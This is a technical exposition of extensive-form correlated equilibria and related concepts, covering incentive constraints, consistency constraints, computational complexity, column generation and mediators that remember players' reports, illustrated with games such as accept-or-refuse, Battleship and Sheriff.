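The trigger in which player 1 plays G and the mediator then recommends X has probability ½, so complying contributes 4 × ½ = 2 and sending Y contributes nothing. When player 2 is told to accept X, player 2 expects a good product, so accepting contributes 10 × ½ = 5 and refusing contributes 6 × ½ = 3. The same holds for Y, and all the other triggers have probability zero, so the plan is an EFCE.

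This EFCE is not an ordinary correlated equilibrium. If player 1 learned the whole recommendation at the start, they would know which signal player 2 will accept and could earn 6 instead of 4 by selling a bad product under that signal. No correlated equilibrium of this game leads to a sale. If player 1 plans to sell a good product under some signal, selling a bad one under the same signal would earn 50% more, unless player 2 is certain to refuse. Player 2 therefore never accepts a good product in equilibrium, and a recommendation to accept could only mean that the product is bad. All correlated equilibria, and therefore all Nash equilibria, give the players payoffs of 0 and 6, compared with 4 and 10 in the EFCE.

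The signal works as a password that player 1 receives only after choosing the good product. If player 1 chooses the bad product, he has to guess the signal. With k signals instead of two, guessing would earn 6/k, so adding signals would deter even a player who had more to gain from selling a bad product.

A trigger deviation can also be written as a matrix that acts on player 1's realisation plans, as in *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2021). The matrix for "when told G, play B and send X" turns the plan "G, then X" into "B, then X". It leaves any plan that starts with B unchanged, because such a plan never triggers the deviation.

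Two papers that state these constraints contain errors that matter for implementation. Zhang and colleagues write a minimum over deviations where they mean a maximum. A minimum would test only the deviator's worst plan. In the main text of Farina and colleagues, the formula for the deviator's payoff omits the leaves that follow the recommended move. A deviator can reach those leaves by making that move and disobeying later, and the formula in the paper's appendix includes them.

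### The dual system for one trigger

Each of these maxima has the same form as the original incentive constraint, so we can replace each with its dual. This gives the system of incentive constraints that von Stengel and Forges use. It has three parts, given here for player 1, where A(σ,τ) is player 1's payoff where sequences σ and τ meet, weighted by chance as before.

The value of obeying, u_σ, satisfies one equation for each sequence σ:

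u_σ = the sum over τ of A(σ,τ)ξ(σ,τ) + the sum of u_σc over all moves c at the information sets that can come next after σ.

The continuation values after trigger ρ satisfy one inequality for each information set J at or below I and each move c there. With σ the sequence that ends with c at J, the inequality is

v_ρ,J ≥ the sum over τ of A(σ,τ)ξ(ρ,τ) + the sum of v_ρ,K over all information sets K that can come next after σ.

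Finally, disobeying must not be worth more than obeying:

v_ρ,I ≤ u_ρ.

The first two lines differ in which row of ξ they use. An obedient player keeps receiving recommendations, so the equation for u moves to a new row with each one. A deviator learns nothing more from the mediator, so the inequalities for v use row ρ for the rest of the game.

For the trigger G in the example, let v₀ be the continuation value at the choice of product, and let v_G and v_B be those at the choice of signal after each product. The system is

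- v₀ ≥ v_G and v₀ ≥ v_B
- v_G ≥ 4ξ(G,a_X) and v_G ≥ 4ξ(G,a_Y)
- v_B ≥ 6ξ(G,a_X) and v_B ≥ 6ξ(G,a_Y)
- v₀ ≤ 4ξ(GX,a_X) + 4ξ(GY,a_Y).

The mediator's plan satisfies it with v_G = 2 and v_B = v₀ = 3, since the limit is 4. The same seven inequalities apply to every other correlation plan, including those with unequal signal probabilities or occasional bad products.

A single test against a fixed opponent would need only these three continuation values for player 1. Here each trigger needs its own continuation values, because the mediator's last recommendation affects what the deviator knows, and so changes the value of the same later decision. For example, the choice of signal after B is worth 3 to a player who disobeyed a recommendation of G and 0 to a player who was told B, which the mediator never recommends. Across both players, the game has ten triggers, 14 continuation values and 38 inequalities.

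There is at most one continuation value for each pair of a trigger and an information set of the same player, so the number of values is at most quadratic in the number of sequences. Long games come close to this bound. A player who can stop or continue at each of n successive decisions has two triggers at every decision, and each trigger needs a value for that decision and for every later one. The total is n(n + 1) values, or 110 when n is 10. If the player could face only one of the ten decisions, 20 values would be enough.

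The more recent *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) writes its incentive constraints in the same way.

In an ordinary correlated equilibrium, the trigger is a whole pure strategy, and a player may have exponentially many. Dualising shortens the list of alternatives to each recommended strategy, but not the list of recommended strategies itself. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing a list of strategy profiles that the mediator may draw. The linear program then has continuation values for each recommended strategy on the list, and its size is polynomial in the size of the game and the length of the list. It finds the best weights for those profiles, but it does not describe the set of all correlated equilibria.

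### All triggers in one maximum

Farina and colleagues arrive at the same linear program from the largest gain over all deviations, which, written out by trigger, is

max over ρ and y of ξᵀA_ρ y − b_ρᵀξ,

where ρ runs over the triggers of both players and y over Y_ρ. Picking one trigger from a list is not a linear problem, but picking a lottery over the list is, and a lottery is worth no more than its best ticket. They therefore give each trigger a weight λ_ρ ≥ 0 and require the weights to sum to 1.

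The gain at a trigger is now multiplied by λ_ρ, which creates the product of two unknowns, λ_ρ and y. Replacing the product by a new vector z_ρ = λ_ρ y removes it. The flow equations F_ρ y = f_ρ become F_ρ z_ρ = λ_ρ f_ρ, which says that the amount of probability entering at I is λ_ρ instead of 1. The deviator's problem is then a single linear program:

maximise the sum over ρ of ξᵀA_ρ z_ρ − λ_ρ b_ρᵀξ

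subject to F_ρ z_ρ = λ_ρ f_ρ, z_ρ ≥ 0 and λ_ρ ≥ 0 for every trigger, and the sum of all λ_ρ = 1.

Its dual has a vector v_ρ for the flow equations of each trigger and one number u for the condition on the weights:

minimise u subject to F_ρᵀv_ρ ≥ A_ρᵀξ and u ≥ f_ρᵀv_ρ − b_ρᵀξ for every trigger.

The first group of inequalities contains the continuation values, and f_ρᵀv_ρ is the value at the information set where the deviation starts. If u is at most zero, the second group becomes the bounds v_ρ,I ≤ u_ρ. Farina and colleagues show in an appendix that this is the program of von Stengel and Forges up to renaming.

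Before the dual step, the problem is a zero-sum game. The mediator chooses ξ to minimize the largest gain from deviating, and an imaginary deviator chooses a trigger and a continuation to maximize the gain. The value of this game is always zero. The deviator can guarantee at least zero by choosing a trigger at their last move and then making the recommended move, and the mediator can keep the gain from exceeding zero by choosing an EFCE, which every game has. In the example, the deviator's gain is 3 − 4 = −1 at the trigger G and 0 at the trigger GX, so the maximum is zero.

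### Choosing the best equilibrium

The set of all correlation plans is a polytope, and the incentive constraints are linear, so the EFCEs form a polytope too. Averaging two EFCEs therefore gives another EFCE, which is not generally true of Nash equilibria. A mediator can also maximise any linear objective over the EFCEs, such as the players' total payoff or the probability of a particular outcome, by solving one linear program. This program has polynomial size if the set of correlation plans has a short description, as it does in two-player games without chance moves.

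Suppose the mediator in the example wants to maximize player 1's expected payoff. Player 2 accepts a product only if it is good with probability at least 0.6, because accepting then yields at least 6, the payoff from refusing. So at most 40 percent of sales can be bad products, and player 1 can earn at most 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8 on average. The mediator reaches this bound by recommending G with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, with the signals chosen as before. If player 1 hears "G", obeying contributes 2.4 to player 1's expected payoff, and switching to B contributes 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. Player 2 earns 6 on average, the same as by refusing every time.

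Farina and colleagues test what a mediator can achieve in larger games. In their version of Battleship, each player hides a ship of length 1 on a separate board of three squares. The players take turns shooting, with two shots each, until a ship sinks or the shots run out. A player gains 1 for sinking the opponent's ship and loses 2 if their own sinks, so the two payoffs sum to −1 if a ship sinks and 0 otherwise. In the best Nash equilibrium, both players hide and shoot at random. Player 1 sinks player 2's ship with probability 5/9 and player 2 sinks player 1's with probability 1/3, so the expected total payoff is −8/9. In the best EFCE, the expected total rises to −13/18 because the probability that both ships survive increases from 1/9 to 5/18.

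The mediator achieves this by telling the players to miss. It knows where both ships should be, and its first recommendation to player 1 is a square that contains the enemy ship with probability only 2/27. Player 2 is then told to miss for certain. Player 1's second shot hits with probability 2/5 and player 2's second shot with probability 1/2, so both ships survive with probability

25/27 × 3/5 × 1/2 = 5/18.

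Player 1 could ignore the first recommendation and fire at one of the other two squares, which would hit with probability 25/54. But if that shot misses, the mediator directs player 2 to the square where player 1 was told to hide. Player 1's expected payoff is therefore 25/54 − 2 × 29/54 = −11/18 from disobeying and 4/9 − 2 × 5/18 = −1/9 from obeying. The threat is stronger when players value their own ships more. As the penalty for losing a ship increases, the probability of a peaceful end in the best EFCE approaches 1/3, while the best Nash equilibrium stays the same.

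Passwords also appear without anyone designing them. In the paper's Sheriff game, a Smuggler loads illegal items and offers the Sheriff a bribe of 0, 1 or 2 not to inspect the cargo. The players may bargain for several rounds, but only the last offer directly affects their payoffs. With up to five items and a single round, the best EFCE gives the Smuggler 2.28 and the Sheriff 1.26. A second round raises these payoffs to 8 and 2. The mediator uses the first offer as a password, which the Smuggler learns only after loading the recommended number of items. A Smuggler who loads more has to guess the password, with at most a one-in-three chance of success, and a wrong offer leads to an inspection. With a third round, the chance of guessing both passwords falls to one in nine.

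### Committing before the recommendation

In coarse equilibria, players must decide whether to obey a recommendation before they hear it, which makes them even easier to persuade. In a normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium (NFCCE), which goes back to Moulin and Vial (1978), players decide once, at the start of the game. Those who commit must follow every recommendation, and those who don't commit receive no recommendations. *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm, 2019) introduced an intermediate concept, the extensive-form coarse correlated equilibrium (EFCCE), in which a player decides at each information set whether to commit to the next recommended move before seeing it.

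Zhang and colleagues describe all three concepts with the same incentive constraint and change only the trigger:

| Concept | Trigger | Row of ξ that a deviator faces | Payoff from complying counts | Dual systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFCE | a recommended move at I | that move's sequence | leaves after that move | one per move |
| EFCCE | arrival at I | the sequence leading to I | leaves below I | one per information set |
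| NFCCE | the start of the game | the empty sequence | all leaves | one per player |

Coarser concepts need fewer continuation values. In the accept-or-refuse game, the EFCE needs 14, the EFCCE seven and the NFCCE five, not counting separate values for the start.

Coarser triggers also give weaker constraints, so every EFCE is an EFCCE and every EFCCE is an NFCCE. Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm prove this by adding constraints. The row for the sequence leading to I is the sum of the rows for the moves the mediator might recommend at I. If a deviator can't gain at any of these recommendations, a deviator who must use the same plan for all of them can't gain either. Similarly, adding the EFCCE constraints at all of a player's first information sets gives the NFCCE constraint.

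The accept-or-refuse game shows that neither inclusion can be reversed. In both lotteries below, player 2 refuses any signal not named in the recommendation.

Suppose the mediator draws "sell G under X" with probability 0.6, "sell G under Y" with probability 0.25 and "sell B under Y" with probability 0.15. This distribution is an EFCCE but not an EFCE. When player 1 is told G, player 2 will probably accept X. Obeying contributes 4 × 0.85 = 3.4 to player 1's expected payoff, while switching to B and sending X contributes 6 × 0.6 = 3.6, so player 1 disobeys. If player 1 has to decide whether to commit before hearing the product, refusing earns at most 3.6, while committing earns 3.4 + 0.9 = 4.3 because it includes the profitable recommendation of B. Committing is also better at player 1's later decisions and at player 2's decisions.

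The following distribution is an NFCCE but not an EFCCE. The mediator draws "sell G under X" with probability 0.5, "offer B under X, and refuse it" with probability 0.3 and "sell B under Y" with probability 0.2. Whenever player 2 sees Y, the product is bad, so an uncommitted player 2 would refuse it. But committing at the start is still worthwhile, because the mediator's advice after X reveals whether the product is good. Player 2 earns 5 + 1.8 = 6.8 by committing, compared with 5 + 1.2 = 6.2 from the best plan without advice, which is to accept X and refuse Y. Player 1 also prefers to commit, earning 3.2 instead of at most 3.

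How much a mediator gains from such commitments depends on the game. Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm computed the highest total payoff under each concept. In a Sheriff game with up to ten items and two rounds of bargaining, the total was 9.078 for the EFCE, 9.565 for the EFCCE and 13.64 for the NFCCE. A third round raised the EFCE and EFCCE totals to 10 and left the NFCCE total at 13.64. In all their Battleship games, the NFCCE avoided every loss, but the EFCCE did no better than the EFCE. In Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes, the three totals were equal for every deck size they tried.

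## When the set of correlated strategies has no short description

A linear program for the best correlated equilibrium needs two groups of constraints. The first group, the incentive constraints, excludes plans that some player would disobey, and duality keeps its description short in every game with perfect recall. The second group ensures that ξ is a correlation plan, meaning that some lottery over pairs of pure strategies produces its entries. These constraints describe Ξ, the set of all correlation plans. Dualising the deviator's problem does not shorten the description of Ξ, which may need exponentially many inequalities in games with chance moves.

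### Consistency constraints

Every correlation plan obeys flow equations in two directions. Let σ_I be the sequence that leads to player 1's information set I. Whenever the mediator's draw contains σ_I for player 1 and τ for player 2, it also contains exactly one of the moves at I. Therefore

the sum over moves c at I of ξ(σ_I c, τ) = ξ(σ_I, τ).

The same holds along each row for player 2's information sets. Von Stengel and Forges call these equations, together with ξ(∅,∅) = 1 and ξ ≥ 0, the consistency constraints. In the accept-or-refuse game, one of them requires the rows for GX and GY to add up to the row for G. Each pair of an information set and a sequence of the other player gives at most one equation, so the number of equations grows at most quadratically with the size of the tree.

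We call a table of numbers consistent if it satisfies these constraints. Every correlation plan is consistent, but other tables can be consistent too.

### Drawing recommendations move by move

For two players without chance moves, the two notions coincide. Von Stengel and Forges prove this in their Theorem 3.9 by turning a consistent table into recommendations, one move at a time from the root down. To draw player 1's move at I, the mediator finds the sequence τ that the moves already drawn for player 2 produce on the way to I. It then picks move c with probability ξ(σ_I c, τ) / ξ(σ_I, τ). The flow equations make these probabilities sum to 1.

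This works because there is only one τ to consider. Without chance moves, player 1's sequence σ_I and the moves drawn for player 2 determine a single path. That path either reaches I or leaves the routes to I at one of player 2's decisions, and τ is player 2's sequence up to that point.

In the accept-or-refuse game, the table from the previous section has ξ(G,∅) = 1, so the mediator draws G. It then draws X or Y with probability one half each. If it draws X, Player 2's answer to X is "accept" with probability ξ(GX,a_X) / ξ(GX,∅) = 1, and the answer to Y is "accept" with probability ξ(GX,a_Y) / ξ(GX,∅) = 0. The result is the lottery ticket "sell G under X, refuse Y". Player 1 needs no signal for a bad product because a player who is told G and obeys never has one to sell.

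### What a chance move breaks

If chance now decides whether the product is good or bad, the mediator has to prepare a signal for each case. Player 2's answer to X must then fit both signals at once, but ξ contains only the probability of the answer with each signal separately, not the probability of all three recommendations together.

Von Stengel and Forges give a small game in which this makes a consistent table impossible to carry out. In a version with payoffs, chance deals each player a red or a blue card, with all four combinations equally likely. Each player sees only their own card and picks L or R. Both win 1 if they pick the same letter, except that when both cards are red they win only by picking different letters. Consider this table, with player 1's moves in the rows and player 2's in the columns:

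| | L on red | R on red | L on blue | R on blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L on red | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| R on red | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| L on blue | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| R on blue | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |

The table is consistent because the two rows for a red card have the same sum as the two rows for a blue card, and the same is true of the columns. According to the table, the players always win, so it also satisfies every incentive constraint.

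No lottery over strategies achieves this. If a pair of pure strategies wins whenever at least one card is blue, player 1's move on blue must equal both of player 2's moves, and player 2's move on blue must equal player 1's move on red. All four moves are then the same, so the players lose when both cards are red. Every pair of pure strategies therefore loses in at least one of the four card combinations, and the most any mediator can achieve is ¾. A linear program with only the consistency constraints would have an optimal value of 1.

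In this game, only eight inequalities need to be added to the consistency constraints to describe Ξ exactly. One of them, "the expected payoff is at most ¾", excludes the table above, and the other seven have the same form and exclude its mirror images.

### Why a general repair is unlikely

Larger games probably have no such fix, because a linear program of manageable size that solved them would also solve Boolean satisfiability, a standard NP-hard problem. That problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes all n of its clauses true, where a clause is a condition such as "x or not y".

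Von Stengel and Forges turn the formula into a game. Chance picks one of the n clauses with equal probability and shows it to player 1, who names one of its literals (variables or their negations). Player 2 learns only which variable the literal contains and declares that variable true or false. Both players receive 1 if the declaration makes the literal true and 0 otherwise.

A pure strategy of player 2 is an assignment of truth values. If the formula is satisfiable, player 2 can use a satisfying assignment and player 1 can name a true literal in every clause, so each player earns 1. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every assignment leaves at least one clause false, and the players lose whenever chance picks that clause. No pair of pure strategies, and no lottery over such pairs, then gives either player an expected payoff above 1 − 1/n.

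The best plan is always an equilibrium here because the players have the same payoff, and a deviation only produces another lottery over strategy pairs, which cannot give a higher payoff than the best plan. Finding the best equilibrium is therefore NP-hard for the EFCE and the EFCCE as well as the NFCCE. Zhang and colleagues note that the problem remains NP-hard without chance moves if there are three players.

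The consistency constraints alone give almost no information about such a formula. If every clause has at least two different variables, some consistent table has payoff 1, whether or not the formula is satisfiable. For the clause "x or y", this table pairs "name x" with "x true, y false" and "name y" with "x false, y true", each with probability ½. Every other clause can have entries of the same kind, because each variable is true with probability ½ in all of them. At most three of the four clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y" can be true at once, so the real optimum is ¾, but the consistent table still has payoff 1.

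The difficulty is choosing the best equilibrium. Polynomial-time algorithms can find an EFCE, and backward induction is enough to check whether a known correlation plan is one. A mediator who will accept any EFCE can therefore avoid this difficulty.

### Triangle-free games

Not every chance move does harm. Farina and Sandholm (2020), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, found a condition under which the consistency constraints are still enough. Two information sets are connected if some path through the tree passes through both. A two-player game is triangle-free if it contains no pattern of the following kind:

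- two information sets I₁ and I₂ of player 1 that follow the same sequence of player 1
- two information sets J₁ and J₂ of player 2 that follow the same sequence of player 2
- connections between I₁ and J₁, between I₁ and J₂, and between I₂ and J₂.

The card game contains the pattern because each player has two information sets at the start and every card of one player can occur with every card of the other. An algorithm can check the condition in polynomial time.

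All two-player games with public chance moves, such as dice that both players see, are triangle-free. If the pattern occurred, there would be a path through I₁ and J₁ and another through I₁ and J₂. These paths must split before J₁ and J₂, because player 2 would otherwise pass through one of these information sets on the way to the other. They cannot split before I₁. If they split at a move by player 1 or by chance, player 1 would remember the difference at I₁, and if they split at a move by player 2, player 2 would remember different moves at J₁ and J₂. So I₁ comes before J₂. The same argument, applied to the paths from J₂ to I₁ and I₂, puts J₂ before I₁. Both orders cannot hold on a path through I₁ and J₂, so the pattern cannot occur.

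Farina and Sandholm prove that every consistent table in a triangle-free game is a correlation plan. Their argument uses the corners of the set of consistent tables. A corner whose entries are all 0 or 1 is a pair of pure strategies, so if all corners are of this type, every consistent table is a lottery over such pairs. A corner with a fractional entry is not a correlation plan. The card table is such a corner, because its zeros and the flow equations force every other entry to be ½.

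One can prove that triangle-free games have no fractional corners by filling in the table in a particular order. Each step either divides an existing entry among the moves at one information set or adds up existing entries. At a corner, each division gives the whole amount to one move, so no fractions arise.

The order in which the probabilities are assigned matters. Suppose player 1 sees a coin toss and then moves, and player 2 moves without having seen anything. One can first divide the total probability between player 2's two moves, then divide each share among player 1's moves after heads and, separately, divide the same share among player 1's moves after tails. Adding these entries gives player 1's overall probabilities. Starting with player 1 would fail, because the entries after heads and after tails might imply different probabilities for the same move of player 2. This game is triangle-free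 although the coin toss is not public, so triangle-freeness covers more than games with public chance moves.

If player 2 instead sees player 1's move but not the coin, all the information sets are connected and no order works. The accept-or-refuse game has this structure when chance decides the quality of the product. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* presents it as a job application, where a strong or weak applicant sends one of two kinds of letter. If both types are equally likely, an EFCE can give the applicant 3.5 and the company 6.5, whereas every ordinary correlated equilibrium ends in rejection and payoffs of 0 and 6. No outcome could give a total of more than 10 on average, so the consistency constraints give the correct maximum total payoff here, although the program can be wrong when a game isn't triangle-free.

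A polynomial description can still be very large. Farina and Sandholm ran tests on Goofspiel, in which chance reveals the prizes publicly. The game has about 3,300 relevant pairs of sequences with three cards per deck and 36 million with five. Their algorithm found a filling order for the larger game in 44 seconds. A commercial solver needed about 200 gigabytes of memory for the EFCE program, 90 minutes to prepare it, and more than 20 minutes for each iteration.

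### The mediator's own decision problem

For games that are not triangle-free, extra variables can replace the missing inequalities. Zhang and colleagues treat the mediator as a single player with its own decision problem. Because the mediator's recommendation to one player must not depend on what another player has privately seen, the mediator knows only the public state at each stage, which is the part of the game that all players know they have reached. It has to choose a move for every information set in the public state that may still matter.

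The resulting structure is the correlation DAG (a directed acyclic graph, in which several paths can lead to the same point but no path returns to its starting point). Each point represents the set of positions possible given the mediator's earlier choices, and each position is labelled with any trigger at which a player has stopped obeying. If two histories of recommendations lead to the same set, the graph merges them. Flow equations on the graph describe all the mediator's randomised strategies, and their projection is exactly the part of ξ that the equilibrium concept depends on. One can then add the incentive constraints and solve a linear program.

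The price is the size of the graph. Let b be the largest number of moves at any decision, d the depth of the tree, and k the information complexity, which is the largest number of private situations, counted over all players, in any public state. Apart from factors that are polynomial in the size of the game, the number of edges is at most

- (b + 1)ᵏ for the NFCCE
- (b + d − 2)ᵏ for the EFCCE
- (bd)ᵏ for the EFCE.

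The bounds come from counting what the mediator may have done in each private situation. For the NFCCE, either the recommendations do not lead there, or they do and continue with one of b moves. For the EFCCE, the player may also have stopped obeying at one of up to d − 2 earlier information sets. For the EFCE, the graph must also record which recommendation the player disobeyed. With b = 2, d = 10 and k = 8, the three expressions are 6,561, 100 million and 25.6 billion. If all moves are public, as in poker, the bounds fall to 3ᵏ for the NFCCE and dᵏ for the EFCCE, but the EFCE bound stays the same.

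The extra factor of d is at least partly due to the difficulty of the problem itself. Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can optimise every linear function over the EFCE or EFCCE version of Ξ in time f(k) times a polynomial, for any function f, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. This holds even in two-player games with only two moves at each decision.

Their proof uses the clique problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a network with n points contains k points that are all linked to one another. Chance gives each player a number from 1 to k, and the player then chooses one of a series of opportunities to exit. Each exit time stands for a point in the network, so a pure strategy assigns a point to each number. The objective rewards the players for choosing the same point when their numbers are equal and linked points when their numbers differ.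 It reaches its maximum only if the network contains k points that are all linked.

In this game, player 2 never moves once player 1 has exited. The probability that player 1 exits at one time and player 2 would have exited at another therefore matters only if a player deviates, as with the entry for (GX, a_Y) in the accept-or-refuse game. The EFCE and EFCCE need such probabilities because a player can deviate partway through play. The NFCCE does not need them, so the result does not apply to it.

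Zhang and colleagues note that their theorem concerns optimisation over Ξ, not over the equilibria. A method for finding the best EFCE without describing Ξ might still be faster, though they know of none. The correlation DAG also does not replace the consistency constraints in triangle-free games, since it can be exponentially large even in some games without chance moves.

### Building the set piece by piece

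Another approach lists only the plans that the optimum needs, instead of describing Ξ in full. Farina, Celli and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies* for a team of two players who can agree on a joint lottery before the game but cannot communicate during it. The team wants to do as well as possible against a third player. Replacing the opponent's best response by its dual gives a linear program with polynomially many variables, but the team's joint plan must again lie in Ξ, and finding the best such plan is NP-hard.

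Their building block is the semi-randomised correlation plan, in which one player follows a pure strategy and the other randomises independently. Such a plan is a consistent table in which all the probabilities of one player's own sequences are 0 or 1. This whole-number condition excludes tables like the one in the card game, where all those probabilities are ½. Every correlation plan is a weighted average of semi-randomised ones, and in their experiments a few were often enough to reach the optimum.

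Column generation finds the useful plans one at a time. A master program computes the best equilibrium that mixes only plans on a short list. A mixed-integer program then uses the master program's dual variables to search for a plan that would improve the result. If it finds one, the plan is added to the list and the master program is solved again. Otherwise, the current solution is optimal. If no mixture of the initial plans is an equilibrium, the master program first minimises the largest gain from deviating, until the list has enough plans to form an equilibrium.

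Zhang and colleagues made the procedure two-sided. For each plan on the list, their master program can keep either player's strategy and choose a new one for the other player, so the same list covers many more correlation plans. The incentive constraints enter the master program in their dual form.

They compared the methods on several games, with a limit of six hours and 64 gigabytes of memory. The ride-sharing game, in which two drivers on a road network compete to serve requests, was the only benchmark they knew of for two-player correlated equilibrium in which the consistency constraints are not enough. The times for finding the best EFCE were:

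| Game | k | Consistency constraints | One-sided column generation | Two-sided column generation | Correlation DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship, 2 × 2 board, 2 rounds | 8 | 0.28 s | 36 min 46 s | 2 min 1 s | 0.17 s |
| Battleship, 3 × 2 board, 3 rounds | 12 | out of memory | over 6 h | out of memory | 1 min 55 s |
| Ride-sharing, 2 time steps | 15 | not valid | 0.56 s | 0.41 s | 0.16 s |
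| Ride-sharing, 3 time steps | 44 | not valid | over 6 h | 6 min 35 s | out of memory |

The correlation DAG was fastest when k was small, even in Battleship, where the consistency constraints are exact. When k was large, only column generation finished. Since k is easy to compute in advance, one can use it to choose the method.

The results for teams were similar. In a three-player version of Leduc poker with k = 4, an algorithm based on a graph of this kind took 3.5 seconds, while two-sided column generation took more than four hours. In a bridge endgame with three cards per player and k = 141, the graph did not fit in memory, but column generation solved the game to within a small error in 53 minutes. The value of the game was about 0.57 tricks. Bridge programs often simplify such endgames by assuming that everyone can see all the cards, which overestimates the value here at 0.66 tricks.

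### Short plans in a set without a short description

Each member of Ξ has a short description, even though Ξ as a whole may not. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* uses this fact to determine exactly how hard it is to decide whether a game has an equilibrium whose total payoff reaches a given target.

The argument works for any number of players once the correlation plan is made shorter. Extending relevant pairs directly to groups of n sequences can produce exponentially many groups. The paper instead keeps one probability for each leaf under obedient play, and one for each leaf that a deviator could reach after disobeying a particular recommendation. The number of these probabilities is at most the product of the numbers of players, information sets, leaves and moves.

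These probabilities are enough to state the incentive constraints, which form the same dual system as before. The paper derives this system by relaxing the maximum in backward induction and does not mention duality.

By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in m dimensions is also a weighted average of at most m + 1 of those points. If a correlation plan has m entries, the mediator can therefore produce it with a lottery over at most m + 1 combinations of pure strategies. Given the right list of combinations, a linear program of polynomial size finds the best weights and checks the target. The problem is thus in NP and, by the earlier hardness results, NP-complete for the EFCE, EFCCE and NFCCE.

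The paper also settles a question that von Stengel and Forges had left open about the agent-form correlated equilibrium, in which a player may disobey at one information set but must follow all later recommendations. Finding such an equilibrium that reaches a target payoff is NP-hard even with two players and no chance moves, where the consistency constraints describe Ξ exactly. This is because a player who deviates and then obeys again follows recommendations in a part of the tree that the original recommendation would have avoided. Checking whether the deviation is profitable therefore requires the joint probability of moves on two different branches, which ξ does not contain.

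| Concept | Two players, no chance moves | Many players and chance moves |
|---|---|---|
| EFCE, EFCCE, NFCCE | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Agent-form correlated equilibrium | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Nash equilibrium | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Ordinary correlated equilibrium | NP-hard | PSPACE-hard |

The paper's most surprising result is in the last row. In games written as a table of pure strategies, the best correlated equilibrium is easier to find than the best Nash equilibrium. In sequential games with many players, the best correlated equilibrium is harder to find, unless ∃ℝ and PSPACE are the same class. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains both NP and ∃ℝ.

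The proof constructs games in which the mediator needs an exponentially large lottery. One player picks values for the variables x₁ to xₙ, and each variable also has a player of its own. The player for xᵢ may have to name the values of the earlier variables, so the mediator's recommendation has to reveal them. That player may also get the chance to bet on xᵢ, gaining 1 for a correct guess and losing 1 for a wrong one. The mediator reaches the target only if the player always declines the bet, which requires both values of xᵢ to be equally likely whatever the earlier values are. In the simplest version, all 2ⁿ assignments must therefore have the same probability.

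The bets have this effect because an ordinary correlated equilibrium reveals the whole plan at the start. In an EFCE, a player who reaches the bet has received no recommendation about the earlier variables, so cannot use one to guess xᵢ. It is still unknown whether the best ordinary correlated equilibrium is equally hard to find with only two players, or without chance moves.

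## Mediators that remember what players report

In the card game with red and blue cards, an EFCE lets the players win at most three times in four, because the mediator has to choose player 2's move on a red card without knowing whether player 1 also holds one. Suppose instead that each player tells the mediator their card before moving, and the mediator remembers it. The mediator can then recommend L to player 1 whatever the cards are. It recommends R to player 2 if both cards are red and L otherwise. The players always win, and since they have the same payoff, neither gains by lying.

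The games built from Boolean formulas become easy in the same way. By the time player 2 declares a variable true or false, the mediator knows which literal player 1 named and can recommend the value that makes it true. Both players earn 1 whether or not the formula is satisfiable, so the best equilibrium can no longer be used to decide satisfiability, which is NP-hard.

In *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2022) proved in general that if the mediator remembers all reports, a linear program of polynomial size finds the best equilibrium, even in games where the best EFCE is NP-hard to find.

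### Reports that players can fake or prove

In a communication equilibrium, which Françoise Forges introduced in 1986, a player sends the mediator a message before each move. The mediator replies with a recommendation that may depend on everything the players have reported so far. Players may lie or stay silent, so the mediator's strategy has to make honesty and obedience each player's best plan.

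In a certification equilibrium, players can prove some of their reports. Forges and Koessler (2003), in *Communication Equilibria with Partially Verifiable Types*, model this by making the set of available reports depend on the truth. Communication equilibria are the special case in which players can prove nothing. Zhang and Sandholm extend the idea to sequential games by giving each information set I a set S_I of messages that a player there can send. S_I always includes the true report "I am at I" and silence. If it includes nothing else, players can withhold information but cannot lie, and Zhang and Sandholm call the result a full-certification equilibrium.

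In the EFCE of the accept-or-refuse game, player 1 learns the password only after obeying the recommendation to choose the good product. In a communication equilibrium, player 1 can choose the bad product, report having chosen the good one, and still receive the password. The mediator can then do no better than in an ordinary correlated equilibrium, where no sale takes place. If player 1 has to prove which product was chosen, the mediator can withhold the password after a bad choice, and a sale is possible again.

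### The mediator as a player

Zhang and Sandholm's construction adds the mediator to the game tree as another player. Each decision in the original game becomes three steps: the player sends a report, the mediator recommends a move, and the player chooses a move. This tree could become exponentially large if it kept a full record of what each player has told the mediator, but two restrictions keep it small.

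Players can only stay silent or send reports that the mediator cannot immediately disprove. If a player has reported information set I and the mediator has recommended move a, the player's next report must name an information set that can follow a at I. This restriction loses no generality, because the mediator can treat any impossible report as silence. Once a player has been silent, the mediator makes no further recommendations to that player.

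Second, only one player may deviate in the tree. Once one has, all the others must report honestly and obey. The mediator's behaviour after two players have deviated does not matter, because an equilibrium only has to deter deviations by a single player.

The messages exchanged with an honest, obedient player simply repeat that player's own sequence. The messages exchanged with a deviator also look like a sequence, namely the one the deviator pretends to have followed. A position in the enlarged tree therefore consists of a node of the original game and at most one false sequence, so the number of positions is at most of the order of

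(number of nodes) × (number of sequences).

The construction assumes that all decision points in an information set lie at the same depth of the tree and that all nodes at one depth belong to the same player. Adding dummy moves is enough to meet both conditions if the information sets have a consistent order in time.

### The linear program

The mediator remembers every report and every recommendation, so it has perfect recall. Its strategies therefore form a sequence-form polytope X = {x ≥ 0, Ex = e}, with one variable for each sequence of the mediator's own moves in the enlarged tree. X replaces Ξ, which had no short description.

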